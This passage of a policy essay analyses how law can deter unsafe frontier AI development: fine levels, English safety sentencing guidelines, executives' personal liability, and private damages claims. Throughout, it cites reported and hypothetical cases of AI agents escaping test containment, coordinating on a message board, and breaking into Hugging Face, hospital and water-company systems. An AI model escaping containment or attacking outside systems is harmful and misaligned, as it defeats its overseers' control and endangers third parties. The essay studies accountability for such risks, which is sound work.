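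A negligence rule works better in this example. If the safeguard is all that reasonable care requires, a developer that installs it owes nothing when a catastrophe happens anyway. Without the safeguard, the developer has a 0.6% chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $120 million, so spending $100 million on it is worthwhile. Shavell concluded more generally that limited assets undermine strict liability more than negligence. This counts against Choi's preference for strict liability, at least for the worst risks. However, a negligence rule works this well only if the developer can tell which safeguard a court will require.

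The state can also fine a developer for skipping the safeguard, without waiting for a catastrophe. If a regulator catches one breach in ten, a fine slightly above $1 billion is enough to deter the breach, and a company with $20 billion can pay it. This is a strong reason to penalise the creation of risk, as Britain does. SB 1047 would mostly have penalised developers only after harm occurred.

A developer could make penalties harder to collect by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. SB 1047 would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure would prevent the state from recovering what it was owed. SB 53's penalty section has no such clause. Article 101 of the EU AI Act bases its percentage on the provider's turnover and doesn't mention a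 parent company's, so the Commission might have to argue that the two companies should count as one.

SB 1047's clause would not have helped against a developer too poor to pay. Legislators could instead require insurance, as American law does for nuclear power plants, though insurers would struggle to price the risk.

### How English courts set safety fines

In England and Wales, the maximum fine for breaching the general duties in the 1974 Act is unlimited, so judges need a way to choose a figure. Since February 2016 they have used the Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015). The guideline has nine steps, but these decisions do most of the work:

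1. **Culpability.** The judge places the firm's fault at one of four levels. Ignoring employees' concerns, or changing nothing after an earlier incident, points to high culpability. Deliberately breaking the law makes it very high.
2. **Harm risked.** The judge combines how serious the possible harm was with how likely it was, which gives a category from 1 (worst) to 4. If the firm exposed many people, or actually hurt someone, the judge considers a higher category or a higher fine within the same one.
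3. **Turnover.** The judge finds a starting point and a range in a table for firms of that size.
4. **Aggravation and mitigation.** Cutting costs at the expense of safety and falsifying documents raise the fine. A good safety record and reporting oneself lower it.
5. **A check against the firm's finances.** The fine must have "a real economic impact" on managers and shareholders, and it must not be "cheaper to offend than to take the appropriate precautions". The judge normally adds any costs the firm avoided.

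For a large firm, meaning one with a turnover of at least £50 million, the starting points are:

| Culpability | Harm category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4 million | £2 million | £1 million | £500,000 |
| High | £2.4 million | £1.1 million | £540,000 | £240,000 |
| Medium | £1.3 million | £600,000 | £300,000 | £130,000 |
| Low | £300,000 | £100,000 | £35,000 | £10,000 |

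Courts can impose these fines even when nobody is injured. In February 2016, a court fined ConocoPhillips £3 million over gas leaks on a North Sea installation, although the leaks hurt nobody.

The figures suit ordinary companies better than giant ones. A starting point of £4 million is 8% of a £50 million turnover, but less than 0.03% of a £15 billion turnover. Judges may go above the ranges for a "very large organisation", and in June 2025 the Sentencing Council strengthened the wording so that courts "should consider" doing so. It declined to set a turnover threshold for "very large" or a formula for increasing the fine. The Council's *Miscellaneous amendments* reports that lawyers consulted by Eversheds Sutherland said judges differed considerably over which firms qualified.

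Law firms disagree about whether the change will matter. Pinsent Masons' *‘Very large organisations’ face higher fines under Sentencing Council guidance* predicts that starting points could rise significantly. Osborne Clarke's *Sentencing Council confirms amendments to guidelines in England and Wales* (2025) expects little difference in practice, because judges were already going beyond the ranges. Even so, past fines were small relative to the biggest firms' turnover. In 2021 a court fined Tesco £7.5 million for placing unsafe food on the market, according to Gough Square Chambers' *Sentencing VLOs*. That was 0.015% of its £50 billion turnover.

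### The guideline applied to an AI developer

Suppose a developer with a turnover of £15 billion is testing how well its agents can hack. The agents have escaped twice, and engineers have asked for a £40 million monitoring system. Managers refuse to buy it and resume the tests. An agent then breaks into a hospital's network, but the hospital shuts it out before any patient is hurt. HSE prosecutes the developer under section 3 of the 1974 Act, and a jury convicts it.

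The judge would probably find high culpability, because managers ignored their engineers and changed nothing after two escapes. The breach risked death, the most serious level of harm. If the judge thinks a death was unlikely, the case falls into category 3, but the number of patients exposed could move it up to category 2. The starting point in category 2 is £1.1 million, within a range of £550,000 to £2.9 million. The judge goes higher because the developer is very large. Cutting costs at the expense of safety raises the fine further, and a prompt report to HSE lowers it. Suppose the judge arrives at £5 million.

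The judge then adds the £40 million that the developer saved, for a total of £45 million. This addition affects the fine far more than the rest of the calculation does. The two sides' experts might disagree about how likely a death was, but moving from category 3 to category 1 raises the starting point only from £540,000 to £2.4 million. The cost of the monitoring system is much easier to establish than that likelihood, since the developer probably has a quote for it.

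A guilty plea can reduce a fine by up to a third, which could cut this one from £45 million to £30 million, less than the developer saved. The judge would therefore need to start with a higher figure. More seriously, £45 million is enough only if the developer is nearly certain to be caught. If HSE detects one such breach in ten, the expected fine is £4.5 million, and the developer still saves money by refusing the system.

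AI regulators could still borrow much of this method. SB 53 specifies only that the penalty depends on severity, and Article 101 lists the nature, gravity and duration of the breach as factors. With a published scale, developers would know in advance that overruling their own engineers would bring a larger fine. The scale should set fines as a percentage of turnover for the largest firms and allow larger fines for breaches that were hard to detect.

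### Stopping an activity and enforcing promises

An order to stop selling a model can cost a developer more than a fine would. If one model earns half of a developer's $20 billion annual revenue, each day off the market costs about $27 million in sales. After 19 days, the developer has lost more than the $500 million needed in the first example. The cost rises automatically with the value of the model, and the developer can end it by fixing the fault. An order to stop an internal test loses no sales directly, but it delays the next model, and a developer in a close race may fear that delay more than lost sales.

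The TikTok Lite case suggests that a threat to stop a product or feature is most believable when few customers rely on it. The law must also allow regulators to carry out the threat, and SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties. That gives California's Attorney General another reason to have sued OpenAI under older laws, which let a court order changes to how the company runs its tests.

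A regulator can also accept a legally enforceable promise from a firm. In Australia, a firm accused of breaching workplace safety law can offer its regulator an enforceable undertaking, and a court can penalise the firm for breaking it. American consent orders work similarly. Facebook agreed to one with the Federal Trade Commission over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating it. The payment was about 9% of its revenue the previous year, three times the share that Article 101 allows. These promises suit AI because the developer and the regulator can agree on specific steps, which avoids the vagueness that made the order against LabMD unenforceable.

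Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can reopen a case if a provider breaks commitments that the Commission has made binding. A daily charge would put more pressure on a provider that refuses to act. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but it only gives the Commission the power to impose fines.

### Does publicity work?

Matthew Johnson used a cutoff in OSHA's publicity policy to find that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices issued a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Because OSHA did not announce the cutoff to the public, it was largely chance whether a workplace fell just above or just below it. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards near workplaces on either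 side.

A press release about one workplace's violations led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious accidents at those workplaces also became less common. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), a draft of the paper, notes that earlier research had found that inspecting a workplace reduced violations at its own later inspections by 28 to 48%. The draft estimated that one press release had the same effect as 40 or more inspections, while the final paper put the figure at 210. The number therefore depends heavily on the method, but even 40 would be a large effect for a press release.

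The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that bad publicity led to improvements at workplaces in areas with strong unions, but not in areas with weak ones. This is probably because publicity helps workers demand safer conditions only if they have some bargaining power.

Few AI engineers have a union, but they have bargaining power because they are scarce and can leave for a rival. They are less likely than factory workers to use it for safety, since most of the people at risk are outsiders. Publicity may also have less effect on companies that are already in the news every day. Most of the workplaces in Johnson's study were not, and a story in the local newspaper could come as a shock. A regulator should still publish its findings, because doing so costs little, and it should list each violation, as OSHA's press releases did.

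### Would heavy penalties discourage disclosure?

A developer that discovers its own breach has to decide whether to report it. Suppose the fine is $500 million and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the breach if the developer doesn't report it. Reporting costs $500 million and silence costs an expected $50 million, so the developer has a strong financial reason to stay silent. Doubling the fine doubles the advantage of silence, which is a serious objection to heavy penalties.

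Small fines can leave hiding a violation cheaper than reporting it. Under SB 53, a developer that reports breaking its framework could owe $1 million. If it hides an incident that it had to report, it could owe another $1 million, but with a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be only $200,000. The sums are so low that reputation probably matters more to the developer, but the fines still give it a slight incentive to stay silent.

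A separate penalty for concealment would help, but in the first example it would have to exceed $4.5 billion to make silence more expensive than reporting. Reducing the fine for developers that report themselves is more realistic. If the fine fell from $500 million to just under $50 million, reporting would be slightly cheaper than silence. Louis Kaplow and Shavell showed in a 1994 paper that a discount like this need not weaken deterrence. A developer deciding whether to break the law still expects to lose about $50 million, whether or not it plans to report itself.

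Aviation has a version of this rule. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident. The English guideline also treats self-reporting as a reason for a lower fine, but it does not fix the discount, so a firm cannot know in advance how much reporting would save it. An AI regulator could publish the discount and reduce it as its inspections improve. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, halving the fine for firms that report themselves would be enough.

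A discount works only for breaches that the developer knows about. A developer that expects bad news from a test can avoid learning of a breach by not running the test. The law therefore also needs a penalty for failing to investigate, large enough that not testing costs more than a discounted fine.

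## Should executives be personally liable?

A fine on a company may cost its executives nothing, so legislators sometimes make them personally liable. The older laws differ mainly in what a prosecutor must prove about the executive's knowledge and conduct.

### Four models

*Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 37* makes a director, manager or similar officer guilty of the company's offence if it happened with the officer's "consent or connivance" or was attributable to "any neglect" on the officer's part. Turner's *Dealing with the controlling mind*, which takes the point of view of a British safety inspector, explains that an officer who consents knows what is going on and agrees to it, one who connives knows about it, and one who neglects has failed in some duty concerning it. The prosecutor must also prove that the company committed an offence, but HSE's *Identifying directors*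 notes that the company need not be convicted. A court can imprison a guilty officer for up to two years and ban them from running companies.

Neglect is the broadest of the three terms. In 2007 the Court of Appeal held that an officer can be guilty without knowing about a danger, if the circumstances should have led them to ask. Local Government Lawyer's *In the line of fire* describes this ruling as arguably as important as the corporate manslaughter law that followed it. HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* states that directors also cannot defend themselves by organising the business so that they never hear about problems.

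Under section 27 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which most states and territories have adopted, company officers have their own duty to exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its safety obligations. They must take reasonable steps to keep their knowledge of safety up to date, understand the hazards of the business and provide the resources to control them. They must also make sure that the company has a way to receive and act on reports of danger, and check that people use it. The prosecutor must prove that an officer failed to take such steps, but not that anyone was hurt or that a court has convicted the company. In 2024 a court in New South Wales convicted a transport company over a worker's injury but acquitted its director, who had taken reasonable steps.

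The American rule in United States v. Park (1975) is harsher. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. The inspectors came back two months after their letter and still found signs of rodents. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction under federal food law because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not. The prosecutor did not have to prove that he intended the violation or took part in it. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

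Park's fine was only $250, but two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, later received three months in prison under the same doctrine after their eggs made thousands of people ill. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The doctrine applies to only a few public welfare laws, and a court would not extend it to AI unless a legislature created a suitable offence.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mostly penalises executives when their company fails to give the regulator accurate information. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can require an online service to provide information and to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the service then fails to answer or gives false information, a named manager who did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this commits an offence. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the service was unsafe. Some of the Act's information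 offences carry up to two years in prison. Officers can also be guilty if a service disobeys certain orders to protect children with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect.

### Don Blankenship

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had found hundreds of violations at the mine the year before. Don Blankenship, chief executive of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had received daily reports of violations and pressed his managers to keep producing coal.

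In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards. It acquitted him of the more serious charges, which concerned false statements to investors and regulators. The judge gave him the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The prison term came to less than 13 days for each death, and the fine equaled about five days of his 2009 pay of $17.8 million.

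The prosecutors had not charged him with causing the explosion, so his sentence was not a punishment for it. Congress had limited the sentence by making a wilful violation of mine safety standards a misdemeanour, however many people it endangered. The mine's security chief received three years for lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed. In this case the law punished lying more severely than tolerating danger, and lies are also easier to prove than a policy of tolerating danger.

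### Does personal liability make firms safer?

There is little direct evidence on whether making executives personally liable improves safety. Britain introduced section 37 along with the rest of the 1974 Act, so the fall in workplace deaths cannot show what section 37 contributed. Australia does not offer a clean comparison either. Victoria never adopted the model Act, but it has its own law making officers liable.

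*What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016), by Schell-Busey and colleagues, pooled dozens of studies of several kinds of corporate offence. Combining measures, such as inspections, advice and penalties, deterred offences more reliably than punishment alone. This fits the findings on workplace inspections, but the review does not isolate the effect of prosecuting executives.

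British banking offers some evidence about holding named managers responsible. Since 2016, banks have had to tell regulators in writing what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. When the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed firms in 2020, about 95% said the regime had improved individual behaviour. The firms were reporting on themselves to their own regulator, so their answers are weak evidence that conduct improved, though somewhat better evidence that firms can tolerate the rule.

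There is also evidence that prosecuting managers can have harmful side effects. In *Prosecution for OHS Offences: Deterrent or Disincentive?* (2007), Gunningham examined Australian mining after prosecutors had charged managers over the Gretley colliery disaster, which drowned four miners in 1996. He found that the prosecutions had made people in the industry defensive and less willing to share information about accidents. A similar reaction among AI developers could be a serious problem, since regulators depend on them to explain failures that outsiders barely understand.

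Personal liability probably makes executives pay more attention to safety, because it threatens things their company cannot easily replace, such as their freedom and career. But nobody has measured how large the effect is, and a badly designed law could lead executives to focus mainly on protecting themselves legally.

### Heads of small firms and large ones

The director of a small firm may have bought the machine, hired the worker and seen the accident, while a large firm may have half a dozen managers between its chief executive and the danger. The House of Lords acknowledged this difference in R v Chargot (2008), reasoning that neglect is harder to infer the further an officer's responsibilities are from the place where the risk arose.

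The people section 37 reaches are therefore often fairly junior or run tiny companies. British Safety Council's *Directors in the dock* cites a nursery manager fined £2,000 in 2022 after a court found that a toddler's death was attributable to her neglect. HSE's inspectors also have to consider whether a company and its director are effectively the same person. HSE's guidance for Scotland, *Proceeding against directors, etc*, generally advises against prosecuting both if the sole director is also the main owner.

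A duty like Australia's can make even a chief executive liable. New Zealand has a similar law, and in 2024 a judge there convicted Tony Gibson, former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, after a falling container killed a worker. Gibson was not managing the work that night, but the judge found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the port kept workers away from operating cranes. In Ireland, by contrast, once a prosecutor proves that an officer's decisions could significantly affect how the company was run, the court presumes neglect unless the officer proves otherwise.

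Frontier developers are large companies, but they train few top models, and their chief executives often take a close interest in each one. These executives may find it harder than the head of a supermarket chain to claim they weren't involved in decisions about a model, but that claim may be easier to make about an internal test. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff resumed testing while the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board. Under section 37, a prosecutor would have to show why the chief executive should have asked about the testing.

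### What the AI laws say about individuals

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act penalize large frontier developers, not their officers. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine providers. A provider can be a natural person, so someone who released a model in her own name could be fined, but the chief executive of a corporate provider could not.

Executives remain subject to other laws, such as the one that makes lying to a federal investigator a crime. A 1990 California criminal statute also requires managers who know of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice to report it to the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees. Managers who knowingly fail to do so can go to prison. However, the danger must fall under a suitable agency's authority and create a substantial probability of death or serious injury, or a serious exposure to a hazard.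 A prosecutor would have struggled to fit OpenAI's July escapes into that definition.

### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida is trying to hold an AI executive personally liable under older civil law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI companies. Nine of its ten counts include him, alleging unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. The remaining count, fraudulent misrepresentation, does not include him.

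The suit concerns ChatGPT's alleged effects on users and the public, including suicides and mass shootings, but Florida's theory could also apply to the escape of agents from tests. Under American law, officers can be liable for wrongs in which they personally took part, but not merely because of their position. Florida therefore alleges that Altman "controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the conduct, chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and benefited from those decisions. This is much closer to consent under section 37 than to Park.

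The most specific example in Florida's complaint is the release of GPT-4o in 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch ahead of a Google announcement and cut months of testing to a week. It also alleges that when safety staff asked for more time, "Altman personally overruled them". The complaint cites an article in the online magazine Futurism for this, not an internal document. If discovery produces a written refusal from Altman, Florida's case against him will be much stronger. On the negligence counts, the state would still have to connect the shortened testing to the harm, for instance by showing that a longer test would have revealed the behaviour that hurt users.

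Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade practices law, along with damages and a court order. "Wilful" includes conduct that a defendant should have known was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to prove the kind of deliberate lawbreaking for which a jury convicted Blankenship. A very rich founder might worry less about the money than about an order restricting what he could do.

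No court has ruled on Altman's liability. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in similar litigation, and notes that product liability law was built for physical goods. OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that by 10 September a federal judge had sent the case back to state court, because Florida's consumer protection claims did not become federal claims just by relying on a violation of federal law.

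On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the order would stop them from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) listed no ruling by mid-November.

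Other plaintiffs have also tried to hold executives personally liable. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October and wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The private *Madison Askins complaint* also alleges that Altman personally "directed, approved, ratified, or controlled" important decisions about ChatGPT. California has been more cautious. Attorney General Bonta's complaint over the Hugging Face attack names two OpenAI organisations and "Does 1-100", a standard placeholder for defendants the state may identify later. Bonta blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, which is an accusation against the company as a whole.

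### Named officers and signed statements

Some AI bills have tried to make responsibility easier to trace. The version of SB 1047 that passed in 2024 would have required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required each developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but the 2026 amendment replaced that text. The EU's 2025 GPAI Code asks signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risks at each level of management. None of these provisions included a personal penalty for the people in these roles.

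New York could go further by adapting a rule it already applies to financial companies. Its Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, requires many banks and insurers to file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by both the company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security. An AI version could require the chief executive to state that the company had followed its safety framework and reported every loss of control. An executive who expected to sign would have a reason to ask about such incidents beforehand, and one who knowingly signed a false statement would be easier to prosecute than one who had only presided over a poor decision.

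The signature has to come from someone with the power to stop a test, though. If a developer could name a safety manager without that power, the law would mostly give the chief executive somebody to blame. Legislators should require the named officer to have it, and should keep the chief executive responsible for any decision to overrule that officer.

### One decision under each model

Suppose the head of security at a frontier developer tells the chief executive in writing that test agents have found a way onto the internet and that a repair will take three weeks. The chief executive replies that the company cannot lose three weeks, and approves the test. The agents escape and break into a water company's control system, but its staff shut them out before anyone is hurt. Suppose too that the developer breached a general legal duty covering this kind of risk.

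| Model | If she read the warning and approved the test | If the warning never reached her |
|---|---|---|
| Section 37 | Strong case for consent | Neglect, if earlier escapes should have made her ask |
| Australian due diligence | Strong case, because she refused the time needed for a repair | Possible case, if she had not ensured that such warnings would reach her |
| Park | Guilty unless she was powerless to prevent the breach | The same |
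| Online Safety Act | No offence in approving the test | No offence in missing the warning |

The result in the last row changes if the regulator asks for all warnings about containment and the company leaves out this exchange. If the chief executive is the named manager and took no reasonable steps to ensure a full answer, she commits an offence even if approving the test was defensible. A rule like this would suit California, given Bonta's dispute with OpenAI over his subpoenas.

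Section 37 works well on these facts because her reply proves what she knew. But it also gives a careful lawyer a reason to tell executives not to put such replies in writing, or to keep the warnings from them. The Australian duty partly removes that incentive, because an executive who avoids hearing about danger may breach the duty by doing so. Prosecutors could also enforce the Australian duty if the agents had never escaped.

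Park goes too far for AI, because a chief executive who had asked sensible questions and received false assurances could still be guilty, in a field where even experts misjudge which safeguards will hold. The Australian duty is a better basis, with civil penalties and disqualification for ordinary failures of diligence. Courts should be able to imprison an executive who knowingly defies an order to stop a test, or who conceals evidence from the regulator. The maximum sentence should be well above Blankenship's one year, because an executive who defies such an order may be risking far more than 29 lives.

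## Should people harmed by a breach be able to sue?

People injured by a breach of safety law usually want damages, because fines go to the state and imprisoning an executive does not compensate them. British law has made damages harder to get since 2013, while California law makes them somewhat easier to get. The AI laws mostly leave victims to rely on ordinary tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

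### Britain's 2013 reform

Section 47 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 has never let anyone sue for a breach of the general duties. It used to let people sue if a breach of the more detailed safety regulations injured them, but section 69 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 reversed that rule. For breaches since October 2013, an injured worker has had to prove negligence, unless ministers have made an exception.

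The reformers' main example was Stark v Post Office (2000). The front brake of a postman's bicycle snapped and threw him over the handlebars. No inspection could have found the defect, but the regulations said employers "shall ensure" that equipment was in good repair, so the Post Office had to pay. Ragnar Löfstedt, a risk specialist who reviewed safety law for the government in 2011, recommended changing strict duties like this one. Ministers also wanted to counter the belief that Britain had a "compensation culture", because they thought this belief led firms to do needless paperwork. HSE's official impact assessment, *Strict Liability in Health and Safety at Work Legislation* (2012), conceded that nobody had presented clear evidence of such a culture.

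The government removed the right to sue for breaches of almost all the health and safety regulations, including those that required only what was reasonably practicable. HSE preferred this to searching more than 200 sets of regulations for strict duties. Löfstedt (2013), in *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, called the change "more far-reaching than I anticipated" and hoped the government would monitor its effects, although HSE had said in its assessment that there would be no review.

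Parallel Parliament's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill Debate* (2013) records the objections of Lord Hardie, a former Scottish judge. He pointed out that under most of the regulations an employer could already avoid liability by proving it had done what was reasonably practicable. He also cited a roofer, Mr Hill, who fell from an unsecured ladder and was left largely paralysed. Hill received just under £2 million because his employer had broken the rules on working at height, but under the reform he would have received nothing, because the court found no negligence.

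Hardie had the better argument. Stark was a reason to change strict duties, but not duties that already gave employers a defence. For duties with a defence, the reform mainly moved the burden of proof from the employer, who has the records, to the injured worker, although the employer still bears that burden in British criminal law.

### What happened to claims

Workplace injury claims had halved before the reform, from 183,342 in 2002/03 to 91,115 in 2012/13, according to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. They then rose for a time. Weightmans' *CRU claims data* (2023) reports 43,728 claims in 2022/23, 42% of the 2013/14 level, which implies about 104,000 claims in 2013/14. Weightmans' *What can we learn about trends in personal injury claims* gives 79,027 for 2019/20 and 45,687 for 2020/21, the first year of the pandemic. The number has barely recovered since, reaching 46,791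 in 2025/26.

These figures do not show a clear effect from section 69. The largest recent drop came seven years later, when many workplaces were closed. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) explain that people can still claim under the old rules for earlier breaches, such as exposure to asbestos, so the reform would also have worked slowly. Critics quoted by Hazards blame the fall on section 69 together with cuts to legal aid and lawyers' fees, and nobody has separated the effects of these changes. The TUC predicted many more accidents, but deaths at work have not risen. HSE counted about 135 in 2013/14, slightly more than in 2025/26.

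The effect on individual cases is easier to see. *Employers' liability and Schrödinger's cat* (Bentley, 2023) reviews four High Court decisions. One judge thought breaching a regulation still amounted to negligence, but the other three disagreed. In Lewin v Gray (2023), a builder suffered catastrophic injuries when he fell while working on a fragile barn roof. Regulations from 2015 required the farmer who hired him to make sure the builder drew up a safety plan, and the farmer had not done so. The builder still lost, because the judge did not think ordinary negligence law required such a plan.

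Bentley concludes that a regulation is more likely to influence a negligence claim if it reflects what most employers already do. A new and very specific regulation may have little influence. This would be a bad rule for AI, where almost every specific duty is new and few practices are settled.

### Negligence per se

American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, or "negligence per se". In Martin v. Herzog (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without lights died in a collision with a car. The law required lights, and New York's highest court held that driving without them was negligence, not just evidence of it. Causation was still a separate question, since the missing lights mattered only if they contributed to the crash.

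California uses a presumption instead. Under section 669 of its Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused death or injury to a person or property.
3. The harm came from the kind of event that the law was designed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

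The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

In the earlier example, a developer violated SB 53 by allowing only 12 of the 30 days of outside testing it had promised. Suppose a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's network and a patient dies. The violation meets the first condition. The family must then show that the other 18 days would probably have revealed the danger and led the developer to fix it, which could be very hard. The developer would also argue that one death is not the kind of event SB 53 is meant to prevent, because the law is aimed at catastrophes. The family could reply that legislators feared attacks on hospitals, even if this one did less harm than a catastrophe, and no court has decided the question.

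SB 1047 would have helped the family less than one might expect. Its main duty was to take reasonable care, so to prove a breach, the family would have had to prove that the developer was careless. A presumption of carelessness would then have added nothing. Specific rules help victims more, because a breach of them is easier to prove than negligence.

A successful case by the state could also help people harmed by a breach. An American company that fully litigates an issue and loses often cannot dispute it again when someone else sues. If Attorney General Bonta proved at trial that OpenAI's containment was careless, organisations that OpenAI's agents attacked might not have to prove it themselves. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to settle without admitting anything.

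### What the American AI laws leave in place

SB 1047 did not let injured people sue under it, and neither does SB 53 or New York's amended RAISE Act, but all three preserve other legal claims. Because the RAISE Act expressly bars private actions, a developer would argue that a victim also cannot use a breach of it to prove negligence. The victim would answer that she is suing for negligence and citing the breach only as evidence. New York courts treat breaking a statute as negligence in itself, but treat breaking an agency's rule as only some evidence of negligence. Rules written by the state's new AI office may therefore help victims less than the Act does.

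Under SB 53, whistleblowers have the main private right to sue. They can get only court orders and lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). California's legislators have considered broader rights in other legislation. CalMatters' *SB 1119* describes a chatbot bill that would let children sue if a violation causes them actual harm.

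Business customers may also be able to sue for breach of contract. *New York's RAISE Act* (National Law Review, 2026) advises companies that buy access to frontier models to make the developer's published safety protocols part of their contracts. A hospital that did this could sue if the developer ignored its own protocol, but the patients could not sue under the contract because they did not sign it.

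Ordinary negligence law also leaves some financial losses uncompensated. In 2015 a gas storage well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, began leaking. The leak lasted almost four months and forced thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses lost customers, but the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that they could not sue in negligence for purely financial losses. If an escaped AI agent shut down a payment network without damaging anyone's property, many shops might likewise be unable to sue for lost sales.

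Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Claimants must still prove causation and, in a negligence case, carelessness.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between governments and the European Parliament. It did so that October, leaving negligence claims to each member state's law.

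The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Even a manufacturer that was not careless must pay for harm caused by its defective product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive makes this easier to prove in two stages. First, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Second, the court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

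- The company does not disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

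The second presumption could make Article 55 of the AI Act useful to victims. A claimant would argue that the duty to mitigate systemic risk is a mandatory safety requirement. The provider would answer that the duty protects society from large-scale harm, not individuals from injury. A Commission decision against the provider would strengthen the claimant's case, because courts can consider a regulator's intervention when judging whether a product is defective.

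The directive has exceptions, though. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge while the company controlled the product, although member states can restrict this defence. Developers would use this defence often, since many dangerous abilities surprise even experts. A free, open-source model released outside any commercial activity is also exempt.

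Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used only for business, data used professionally, and harms such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have claimed for the July attack. A patient injured by an AI-assisted attack on a hospital might be able to claim if the model was on the market and a court found its safeguards defective. The manufacturer could not reduce what it owed her by blaming the criminal who exploited the defect.

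### Would private suits improve safety?

Private claims compensate victims, which public enforcement rarely does, and give someone other than the state a reason to enforce the duty. Thompsons Solicitors' *The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill* (2013) compared 78,000 workplace injury claims a year with about 1,000 HSE prosecutions, and argued that civil courts did over 90% of the enforcement. The firm represents injured workers, its comparison ignores HSE's inspections and notices, and many of the claims also alleged ordinary negligence. Still, the figures show that victims could rarely rely on a prosecutor.

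Private suits can also uncover things that a regulator has missed. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer, Wilbur Tennant, sued the chemical company DuPont over the deaths of his cattle. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, found that the company's files contained years of research on the dangers of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. He sent the evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency in 2001, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over claims that it had withheld information from the agency. A suit against an AI developer could similarly uncover internal test results showing dangers that the regulator didn't know about.

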